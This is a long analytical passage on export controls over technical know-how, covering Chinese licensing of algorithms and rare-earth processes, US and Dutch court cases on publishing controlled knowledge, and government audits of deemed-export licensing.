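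China's separate regulation on dual-use items has been in force since December 2024 (CSET's *Regulation of the People’s Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026) is a translation). Under China's export control law, an export includes supply by a Chinese citizen or organization to a foreign person, even inside China. A Chinese laboratory that taught a German student a listed process could therefore need a license, much as an American laboratory would if the student were Chinese.

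### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020, the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. That month, China added technology that recommends content to users based on their personal preferences to the restricted part of its catalogue. The entry, which still appears in CSET's translation of the 2025 version, covers learning those preferences and matching content to them through continuous training on massive data. It names no company, but it clearly fits TikTok. From then on, ByteDance needed a Chinese license to transfer its recommendation algorithm to a buyer.

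No sale followed in 2020. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of the American business. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over much of it. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the venture and ownership of the algorithm, which the venture uses under license and retrains on American users' data.

This outcome fits the view that the 2020 entry gave Beijing influence over the terms. China accepted a deal in which Americans could use the algorithm but did not own it. But the entry may not fully explain the outcome. American judges had blocked the 2020 ban that was supposed to force a sale, and ByteDance had its own commercial reasons to keep its most valuable technology.

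### Rare-earth know-how

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced license requirements for know-how in mining, separating, smelting and recycling them and in making magnets, and for help setting up or repairing the production lines. The announcement listed teaching, joint research, employment and consulting among the ways of exporting this know-how. Bucy's panels had ranked much the same channels near the top of their list.

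The controls had barely taken effect when China suspended them for a year in November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On November 9, 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, the ministry extended it to January 10, 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspended measures include controls on some processing technologies, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China still requires licenses for seven other rare earths under rules it introduced in April 2025.

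The know-how remains restricted during the pause, however, because China's catalogue of prohibited technologies already bans the export of important methods for separating rare earths and making magnets, and the truce left that ban in place. In June 2026 the ministry also set up a system for reporting violations that involve strategic minerals. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, informants can report illegal technology transfers through licensing, joint research, employment or consultancy, and those who give their real names may receive a reward. A government can use a control on metal to bargain, stopping shipments when talks go badly and restarting them when talks go well. Doing the same with know-how is riskier, because the government can't take back what engineers teach during a pause.

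### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Chinese startup Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks on its own. The company moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and reduced its Chinese workforce. According to the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company at a valuation of more than $2 billion.

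China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether Meta's deal with Manus complied with the laws on export control, technology trade and overseas investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that the ministry was considering whether Manus had needed an export license to move its staff and technology to Singapore. If it had, the export was the move itself, which happened months before Meta made its offer.

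In the end Beijing used its rules for reviewing foreign investment instead. On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. Zhou thinks the likely motives included concern about technology exports, data and the attempt to escape Chinese jurisdiction. In his view, Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology and people come from, even if the company has moved to Singapore.

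The order's legal basis is open to question. *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, by the consultancy Trivium China, points out that the investment rules apply to transactions within China, while Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Trivium also doubted that Beijing could easily enforce the order against two companies outside the country, but the companies complied. In August 2026 Manus announced that it would operate independently again and would delete some user data going back to late December as part of its separation from Meta, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2B Deal* (2026).

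The order reversed the sale, but Meta's staff kept what they had already learned from Manus's engineers. How much they learned is not public. The case is good evidence that a government can stop a company from being sold, even after it has moved abroad, but much weaker evidence that a government can keep the know-how at home.

Since then China has acted earlier in the process. Rules on outbound investment that took effect in July 2026 cover technology a company transfers as part of an investment abroad, including technology contributed in exchange for shares, according to Zhong Lun. Under a new regulation on leaving and entering the country, officials may forbid a citizen to leave China for breaking the rules on technology exports in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism.

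Some restrictions apply even when no one has violated a rule. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that China has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026, and that by September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to travel. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarizes the reporting.

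Keeping an expert in the country is probably the most direct way to control tacit knowledge, because officials do not have to work out what she knows or whom she might tell. But it also gives talented people a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict, a possibility Bloomberg raised. Trivium China had warned after the Manus order that a harsh policy could discourage founders from starting companies in China at all.

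## What courts have decided about publishing and teaching controlled knowledge

A license requirement for know-how makes people ask the government for permission before they speak, which American lawyers call a prior restraint. Courts presume that a prior restraint violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, but they are more willing to let the government punish speech afterwards if it was part of a crime. The outcome of an export control case depends largely on this difference and on whether the speaker was helping a particular client or addressing the public. The main cases come from aerospace, nuclear weapons, cryptography and influenza research.

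### Teaching a foreign customer

In the 1970s Edler Industries, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French company technical help and data on a manufacturing technique called tape wrapping. The State Department refused to license the export, but Edler had begun the work while its applications were pending and continued after the refusal. The government prosecuted the company and Vernon Edler, and both were convicted. Judge Ely of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recorded that the company was fined $25,000 and that Vernon Edler received a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody.

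Edler argued that technical advice is speech, so the government could not require a license for it. The Ninth Circuit accepted part of this argument in 1978, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explained in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). The court read the arms rules as covering only data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a military use. Under this reading, the rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign company obtain military technology and did not restrict the ordinary exchange of scientific ideas. The trial judge had read the rules more broadly, so the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial. It rejected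 Edler's larger argument, however, because it did not regard teaching a customer under such a contract as protected speech.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, compared the Edler contract to a conspiracy. Someone who agrees to help rob a bank and supplies useful information cannot claim that he was only speaking. The office admitted that the comparison was imperfect, since a French company breaks no American law by making weapons in France, but argued that the government has a compelling interest in preventing such help and can regulate only the American side of the deal. In a footnote, it went further than the court had and suggested that the foreign company's present intentions may not matter much, because the danger lies in the technical capacity that the help creates, which the United States cannot control afterwards. Bucy's task force had made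 the same point about know-how five years earlier.

The office thought a university lecturer and an engineer who discusses theory at home with foreign friends were in a different position, because neither has joined a foreign project. It considered a license requirement for their speech presumptively unconstitutional unless there is something like a grave and immediate threat to national security, even if they have reason to know that someone may take the information abroad and use it to make arms. It placed sales presentations in between, and expected courts to allow licensing for them because commercial promotion has less protection than other speech.

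George Posey, the defendant in *United States v. Posey* (1989), sold unclassified technical data on aircraft, much of which he had obtained from the government through Freedom of Information Act requests. The FBI learned from a wiretap that he was arranging sales to South Africa, and officers caught an associate at the airport with manuals for the C-130, a military transport plane. At trial, a former Defense Department official testified that the department considered documents released under the act to be in the public domain, and the government then dropped one of the arms export charges. But South Africa was also under American sanctions, and the sanctions law had no exemption for public information. The Ninth Circuit upheld Posey's conviction on the remaining charges and, relying on its earlier decision in *Edler*, rejected his claim that the First Amendment protects the export of publicly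 available data.

*Posey* is hard to reconcile with advice the executive branch had received a few years before. In *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that it could not conceive of circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information already in the public domain. An appeals court ruling carries more weight than an opinion by government lawyers, but Posey was shipping manuals to a customer in a sanctioned country, so his case is poor authority for stopping someone from publishing the same manuals.

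### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland believed that citizens needed such information to debate nuclear weapons and maintained that it was already public. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and on March 8 the government sued to stop publication.

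The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act rather than export control law. The act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified them. This includes data that a private citizen works out herself and the government has never possessed. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it. The act forbids anyone to communicate restricted data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation, and it lets the government seek an injunction, a court order to stop.

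In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction against publication of a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. He found that it contained vital concepts that were not public. Some of its facts were public, but he thought that selecting and combining them took skill, so the finished account could be dangerous even where its parts were not. He feared that the article could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He did not believe it would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, because a country would also need a large industry and capable scientists. Defense lawyers argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually, and Warren replied that in the history of weapons a delay can matter a great deal.

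The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren reasoned that the earlier case was different because the history concerned past events, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered the material.

His decision rested on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but later judges could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might open the way to nuclear war. Warren compared the sizes of the two harms without estimating how likely the article was to lead to nuclear war. On the same reasoning, a judge could ban any publication with a remote chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Warren himself was uneasy about stopping the article. To his knowledge,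 no American court had ever issued such an order against a publication, and he first offered both sides mediation by a panel of scientists and media representatives.

The injunction lasted about six months. Other newspapers then printed the information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, and the government abandoned the case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1, and the magazine ran the article in November. No higher court therefore reviewed Warren's reasoning or decided whether the government can treat a private citizen's work as born secret. The order was also limited in practice because it did not bind people elsewhere who had assembled similar material. The litigation produced only predictions about whether the article would help any country build a weapon.

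### Encryption source code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and private letters, but it can also hide a foreign government's messages from American intelligence, so the State Department kept encryption software on the Munitions List. A 1978 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that requiring licenses for cryptographic ideas and information was an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, but the department kept the requirement.

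In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP. People posted it on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then the program was in use around the world. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, because the government did not restrict printed books. In 1997 the program's American publisher printed the code of a new version, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

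The engineer Philip Karn sued after the State Department told him that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in it, but would need a license to export a disk containing the same code. A federal judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996, holding that courts could not review the decision to list the disk and that the restriction was aimed at what the software could do, not at the ideas in it. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the government had moved encryption software to the Commerce Department's rules. Further changes to those rules made the dispute outdated before any court reached a final decision.

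As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license. He sued, and the district court held that source code is speech. When the Commerce Department took over the controls, he added the department as a defendant. In 1997 the same court struck down the new rules as well and barred the department from enforcing them, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press described in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

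A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority found that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another, and that the licensing system lacked the safeguards the First Amendment requires of a prior restraint, including a firm time limit. Officials could take as long as they liked to decide an appeal against a refusal. The dissenting judge regarded source code mainly as a way of making a computer do something. One of the judges in the majority also saw merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library, a digest of internet law cases.

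The ruling stood for less than five months before the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on September 30, 1999, so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Before they could, the government relaxed its rules again, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the district court ended his suit in 2003 without deciding whether they were constitutional.

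Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption source code on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could print the program in a textbook but would need a license to export it in electronic form, as the American Journalism Review reported. The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people write such code to perform a task, not to express ideas. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighboring states, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls. The judges recognized that code also performs functions and that national security might outweigh the interest in exchanging it freely, and they left the trial court to consider this under the relaxed rules. *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (Fromer, 2001)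 discusses the decision. Unlike the Ninth Circuit's opinion, the decision remains in force, but it establishes only that the government must justify such a control, not what justification would be enough.

The government loosened the controls in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, and over the next few years it let companies export stronger encryption. Under a rule of January 2000, people could put publicly available source code on the internet if they notified the government, and companies could sell most retail encryption products abroad after a single technical review. The lawsuits probably contributed, since each big change in the rules came after the government lost a ruling in Bernstein's case. But American software companies were also complaining that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and the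 controls could do little about programs that anyone could already download. The relaxation is therefore weak evidence about how the courts would have ruled.

It is also uncertain how far the decisions would help someone who wanted to publish the weights of an AI model. The judges in *Bernstein* treated source code as communication because programmers read it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. A court might find that publishing weights communicates something to researchers who study models, or it might equally follow the dissent and treat the weights mainly as a working machine.

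### A professor's drone research

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasmas, which are electrically charged gases. In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company he partly owned, to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of military drones, and Roth worked on the project as a consultant. The contract barred foreign nationals. Roth nevertheless brought in Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student. The team at first kept Dai away from the controlled data, but Dai later got access to the weekly reports. Another student, Sirous Nourgostar, who was Iranian, had access to the test equipment, and Roth planned for him to take over from Dai.

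The university's export control officer told Roth that the data needed a license and warned him not to take any of it on a lecture trip to China in May 2006. He took a printed report, a flash drive holding other reports, and a laptop containing a related proposal with controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files in China, but while there Roth had Dai email him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's address. In 2008 a jury convicted him on all counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of unlicensed export and one of wire fraud. He received a four-year prison sentence.

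Roth appealed, and the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011) is the leading decision on what an academic must know to be guilty. The Arms Export Control Act punishes only willful violations. The court held that Roth had to know his conduct was unlawful, but rejected his argument that he also had to know the data were on the Munitions List. A defendant who acted by mistake, through negligence or in the sincere belief that the conduct was legal would still have a defense, as the trial judge had told the jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Several other appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit, apply the same standard, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Weighs In on Issue of Willfulness in Prosecutions*.

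The Sixth Circuit borrowed this standard from a Supreme Court case about selling guns without a license. The Supreme Court requires more knowledge under tax and banking laws, because they are so technical that people can break them while doing something apparently innocent. The Sixth Circuit thought exporting military data was different, since only educated people with unusual access can do it. That reasoning is fair for a contractor on a weapons project but less convincing for know-how in general, where an apparently innocent lesson can be an export depending on the student's past citizenship and the exact technique. Roth had little room to argue that he was confused, because he knew that the type of funding usually brought export controls, he had signed a subcontract acknowledging them, and several people had warned him.

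Roth had told the university's officer that the subject of the research was in the public domain. He had published on the general topic, but publishing a theory does not make new test results public. He also could not easily use the exclusion for fundamental research, which reflects a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189. The Air Force had closed the project to foreign nationals and marked many of its reports as controlled, so the team could not freely share its results. On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not yet military because the next tests would use a civilian aircraft. The court answered that the controls apply at every stage of a project whose goal is a military drone. It did not rule on the research exclusion, and Roth did not raise the First Amendment among his three grounds of appeal.

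The Ninth Circuit considered the exclusion directly in 2023, in the case of Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer convicted of a scheme to send specialized microwave chips to China. Shih claimed that the chips were the product of fundamental research. According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), the court rejected this claim because witnesses had testified that the chips had practical uses and Shih's own business plans pointed to a particular customer. The two cases suggest that judges will examine the purpose and terms of the work even when it is done in an academic setting, though neither case involved a scientist who wanted to publish openly.

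### The influenza paper

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The work could help health officials recognize a dangerous strain, but it might also help someone make one. The Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed an export license to publish his paper in the American journal *Science*. Officials thought an export license was the only instrument they had, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

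Fouchier at first refused to apply for a license. He could have faced up to six years in prison, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons. He eventually applied under protest, the government granted the license in April 2012, and the paper was published. Erasmus still went to court because it regarded the case as a matter of principle for scientific research, as DutchNews reported in *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013).

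In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. Erasmus had relied on the European exemptions for basic scientific research and public-domain information. The judges read them narrowly because the law is meant to prevent the spread of weapons. They thought making the virus airborne was a practical aim, and that Fouchier's team had produced something new even if its methods were known. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that, under the ruling, similar Dutch studies would also need a license before publication.

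The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in the summer of 2015 (The Trench dates this to July 15, the UNODA slides to June 22). It held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for and received a license, which left no dispute to decide. The 2013 ruling no longer stood, but Erasmus had not established that such papers are exempt, and the government had not conceded it. The next Dutch virologist in this position would have no binding decision to rely on and would be safest applying for a license.

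### Known recipients and the public

Courts were willing to let the government punish people for supplying particular recipients. The Ninth Circuit accepted this in principle in *Edler*, and appeals courts upheld convictions in *Posey*, *Roth* and *Shih*. In those last three cases, the recipients were identifiable and prosecutors had evidence that the defendants knew they were breaking the law. It is less clear how the First Amendment applies to an ordinary deemed export, such as a professor explaining an unpublished method to a foreign student who works for nobody abroad. The student is a known recipient, as in *Roth*, but the professor has not joined a foreign project. In that respect she resembles the lecturer the Office of Legal Counsel thought the Constitution protected.

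All five disputes over publication ended before any court made a final ruling on whether a government may require permission to publish. The American government dropped its case against *The Progressive* and changed the rules while Karn, Bernstein and Junger were suing. In the Dutch case, the government granted the license, which removed the dispute. The governments' own actions ended these disputes. A government that expects to lose can avoid a precedent by relaxing a rule or granting a license, so the lack of a final ruling against such licensing is little evidence that it is lawful. Some licensing requirements might still be upheld, since Judge Warren was prepared to stop a publication when Congress had passed a specific law and the feared harm was extreme.

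The Office of Legal Counsel had drawn roughly the same boundary for dual-use technology in July 1981. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, courts would probably uphold a licensing system only if it was confined to exports likely to cause grave harm, while a law that punished people afterwards could cover far more. The threat of later punishment may be enough for tacit knowledge, since officials can interrupt the help before the recipient has learned everything. It is much less useful for a document or a program, because the information is already out by the time prosecutors can act. Only licensing could come early enough to prevent the release, and it has the weakest support in the courts.

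## What license records and government audits show

A license requirement can stop the release of know-how only if employers apply for licenses and follow the terms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, and the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General have examined how well licensing works for deemed exports. Their reports are good evidence of what officials did but much weaker evidence of how much controlled knowledge foreign governments obtained.

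### Few applications and fewer refusals

In fiscal year 2001 the Commerce Department approved 822 deemed export applications and rejected 3, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Deemed export licenses made up almost a tenth of all the export licenses the department approved. Most of them allowed people from "countries of concern" to work with advanced computers, electronics or telecommunications in the United States.

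The next six years were similar, as figures that BIS gave the Deemed Export Advisory Committee show.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Returned without action | Processing time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 16% | 87 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 7% | 62 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 13% | 42 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 10% | 40 |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 13% | 40 |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | 14% | 40 |

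BIS returns an application if it is incomplete or if the employer did not need a license, so a return is not a rejection. Rejections stayed below 1 percent of applications, and in one year BIS rejected only one. Three American companies submitted 54 percent of the applications BIS had recently processed.

The low refusal rate does not prove that officials were lenient. Firms seldom apply unless they expect approval, as CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out about exports to China. An employer who expects a refusal can hire someone else or keep the foreign engineer away from the controlled work, and neither decision appears in the statistics.

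BIS also approved most applications for people from countries under American embargoes. It approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranians and Iraqis in fiscal years 2000 to 2003, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004). BIS's general policy was to deny exports to Iran and Iraq, but its lawyers had advised in 1997 that the ban did not apply to Iranians and Iraqis in the United States. The inspector general objected that this advice did not address the concept of a deemed export.

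### Conditions that nobody checked

Almost every deemed export license comes with conditions. A condition might forbid an engineer to use a high-performance computer unsupervised, or to help design computers above a set speed. Defense Department officials told GAO that in many cases such conditions were critical to their willingness to recommend approval. The high approval rate therefore depended partly on employers obeying the conditions.

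Commerce rarely checked whether firms followed their license conditions. In 2002, officials told GAO that staff did not regularly visit firms because they had other priorities and too few resources, and because some conditions were hard to enforce. Two years later, the inspector general found that BIS still made no inspections, so a company could keep receiving licenses even if it had not followed the conditions of its last one. BIS started a monitoring program in fiscal 2006 and ended it after fiscal 2007, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2011). Many licenses nevertheless stated that Commerce would monitor compliance.

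The inspector general also looked at two of the Commerce Department's own scientific agencies. One of them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had a controlled machine tool of a type that can make precision missile parts. The laboratory that housed it had about 45 foreign guest researchers at any time, and it was unclear which of them could use the machine or read its manual. The institute's officials had assumed that the exclusion for fundamental research covered their work, and did not know that teaching a foreign researcher about controlled equipment could require a license even if the research itself did not. The inspector general did not establish that any of the guests had learned anything they should not have. Small companies probably misunderstood the controls too, since scientists inside the department that runs them did.

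### A million visas and 3,178 people

In a 2011 audit, GAO found that the government approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled workers, for nationals of 13 countries of concern from fiscal 2004 to 2009. The count covered engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences. Over the same period, Commerce issued deemed export licenses covering 3,178 people from those countries, or about one person for every 330 visas.

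This ratio is not a violation rate because, as GAO acknowledged, an H-1B visa holder does not necessarily need a license. Many worked with technology that was not on the control list, or in fundamental research. Commerce added that employers could use a license exception to share some controlled technology with nationals of three of the 13 countries, and these releases do not appear in the licensing data. Some licenses may also have been for foreigners on other temporary visas, since the rule covers them too.

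GAO's breakdown by country shows that the overall ratio can be misleading. One unnamed country accounted for 818,468 of the visas but only 444 of the people with licenses. Another had 148,998 visas and 2,184 people with licenses, a rate 27 times as high. It is more likely that the rules required fewer licenses for the first country, or that its nationals did different work, than that employers were 27 times as careful about the second country's nationals.

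Commerce's defense of the ratio was also weak. It argued that the number of deemed export licenses was about right because roughly 0.3 percent of ordinary exports need a license, close to the proportion in GAO's comparison. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two proportions should match.

GAO also found that Commerce had almost stopped screening visa applications for possible unlicensed deemed exports. It screened about 54,000 applications from abroad in fiscal 2001 and 150 in fiscal 2009. Commerce said it now followed up intelligence and other leads, and this led to better investigations, but it gave GAO no documents to support the claim. It is hard to tell how much the change mattered, because Commerce had no system for tracking the outcomes of the 160 or so cases that the earlier screening had produced for field offices to follow up, so nobody knew how many were real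 violations.

Between fiscal 2004 and 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing controlled technology to people from 25 countries, and it barred one company and two individuals from exporting for 20 years. These cases set a minimum for the number of violations, and the true number could be slightly higher or many times higher.

### The proposal to tighten the rule

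In 2004 the inspector general recommended two changes that would have required many more licenses. The first would have changed the definition of "use" so that any one of its six activities would count, because the inspector general thought one employee would seldom do all six. The second would have based the license requirement on a person's country of birth, even if the person had since become a citizen of a friendly country.

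BIS asked for public comments on both ideas in March 2005 and received 311. Many of the companies and universities that replied argued that the changes would cover routine work by foreign students and employees and create a large, mostly unnecessary burden. BIS withdrew the proposal in May 2006. It decided that a person's chosen citizenship mattered more than their birthplace, and it kept the narrow definition of "use".

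The Deemed Export Advisory Committee pointed out that, under that definition, two people working together could each learn three of the six activities without a license and between them know all six. The committee still advised keeping the definition if BIS did not adopt its larger reforms, because people understood it reasonably well.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, considered its research exempt until a Commerce presentation in 2007 raised doubts. Commerce then told it to apply for licenses, according to NIH officials, and from August 2008 to December 2009 it submitted 37 applications. Commerce approved 28 and returned 9. It also asked NIH to explain why foreign scientists had worked in its laboratories without licenses. At the end of 2009, a Commerce official told NIH orally that it could claim the research exemption after all, though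 the definition had not changed. GAO reported the episode as a sign of continuing confusion. The episode also suggests that some of the licenses counted in the statistics were probably unnecessary.

### High walls around small fields

When BIS withdrew its proposal, it announced that an independent committee would review the whole rule. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, chaired the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, whose members came mostly from industry and universities. In December 2007 the committee concluded unanimously that the rule "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose".

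Its main argument was that the United States no longer led in most fields of science. Foreigners could often learn elsewhere what they could not learn in an American laboratory, and Americans increasingly needed knowledge created by others. American universities were also awarding two-thirds of their engineering doctorates to non-citizens. A strict rule could therefore weaken the country's defense as well as its economy.

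The committee recommended "high walls" around "small fields", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with serious military consequences, such as nuclear weapons, toxic biological agents and stealth. Outside experts would review the control list every year, and anyone who wanted to keep an item on it would have to justify doing so. An employer would not need a license for knowledge that was readily available abroad or for fundamental research. Companies and universities with good compliance records could become "trusted entities", which would make most remaining decisions themselves and undergo an annual audit.

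For people, however, the plan was stricter than the existing rule. Officials would assess each person's probable loyalty from country of birth, earlier places of residence, citizenship and activities. The committee saw little sense in treating someone who had just moved from Iran to Britain the same as someone who had made that move as a baby.

Twelve business groups, including the National Foreign Trade Council, objected in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in February 2008 (NFTC, 2008). They agreed that the government should control fewer technologies but complained that the committee had not explained how to choose them. They compared the loyalty checks to Top Secret clearances for thousands of foreigners. They also warned that if the list stayed long while more people needed licenses, applications would rise from fewer than a thousand a year to many thousands, and companies would move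 research abroad.

The groups had a commercial interest in looser rules, and the predicted surge in applications was their own estimate. But they had found a real weakness in the plan, because detailed inquiries into people's lives are practical only if few technologies require them, and control lists are hard to shorten. The committee itself reported that when the government had earlier asked industry to propose a shorter list, the combined proposals ran to more than 600 pages, because no company would accept that its own technology was unimportant. BIS has kept both its citizenship test and the narrow definition of "use".

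### Advice and enforcement at universities

Universities are an unusual enforcement problem because much of their research is exempt while some of their equipment and sponsored projects are not. In 2006 GAO recommended that Commerce use immigration and student data to find the companies and universities most in need of advice. Commerce planned to contact about 300 of them in 2007 and 2008 but ran short of money and reached only about 11 percent. When GAO examined compliance at universities in 2020, their officials told it that government guidance did not deal well with issues more common on campuses than in industry, such as fundamental research.

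GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) examined whether agencies were concentrating on the universities at greatest risk, drawing on interviews with officials in Washington and 15 field offices. American universities had more than 2 million foreign students and scholars in 2019, too many for officials to monitor. Commerce had not identified any risk factors to guide its visits to universities. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities, but it and the FBI each relied on a single risk factor.

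The agencies have since carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations. In June 2022 Commerce selected 20 universities using three risk factors and assigned an agent to each, and by the end of fiscal 2023 the program covered 29, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. GAO checked whether the agencies had adopted new procedures, not whether fewer controlled secrets left the universities. Its public report omits details about the difficulties of enforcing the rules on campuses because the agencies considered them sensitive.

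Universities and companies can also report their own violations to BIS. In fiscal 2023 BIS said it would treat deliberately concealing a significant violation as grounds for a heavier penalty. Voluntary disclosures can reveal transfers for which nobody sought a license. But the number of disclosures doesn't reliably show which universities break the rules most often, because a university with a large compliance office will find more of its own violations than one that never checks for them.

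### The exemption for advanced chips

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computer chips, the equipment for making them and related technology. It applied a presumption of denial to the main new categories, meaning that officials refuse a license unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under the usual deemed export rule, American chip companies would also have needed licenses to share the newly controlled technology with their Chinese engineers in the United States. BIS exempted such sharing from the new requirement, as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) explains. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared the decision.

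Officials thought that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would unlawfully pass the technology to China. Similar concerns had helped defeat the 2005 proposal, but this time the technology was among the most sensitive on the control list.

The inspector general warned that the exemption could pose a significant risk, because a license application gives officials the information they need to judge whether someone is a suitable recipient. The alert asked BIS only to consider a plan for reducing the risk, not to reverse its decision. BIS then asked for public comments on the exemption. Most comments supported it, and some commenters predicted that a license requirement would hinder recruitment and force out experienced employees. BIS kept the exemption and declined to write a plan.

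A year later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China's Military-Civilian Fusion Strategy* (2024) returned to the subject. It objected that the public's responses did not address whether BIS should do anything about the risk, because BIS had asked only whether to keep the exemption.

BIS replied that companies already protect their own secrets by limiting access to sensitive files, vetting employees and requiring them to sign nondisclosure agreements, because a leak could ruin the business or lead to penalties. The inspector general answered that BIS had no program to assess whether these protections worked. BIS eventually agreed with the recommendation to do more and said it was planning further outreach to chip companies.

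BIS's argument is plausible for a large chipmaker, whose manufacturing process is worth billions of dollars. It is weaker for small firms, since Commerce's enforcement staff told GAO in 2011 that many small and medium-sized employers had no way to protect sensitive technology. A company also wants to keep its process from competitors but, unlike the government, may care little about a foreign military use that does not reduce its sales. And although a nondisclosure agreement can forbid an engineer to hand over documents, she still takes her skills to her next job.

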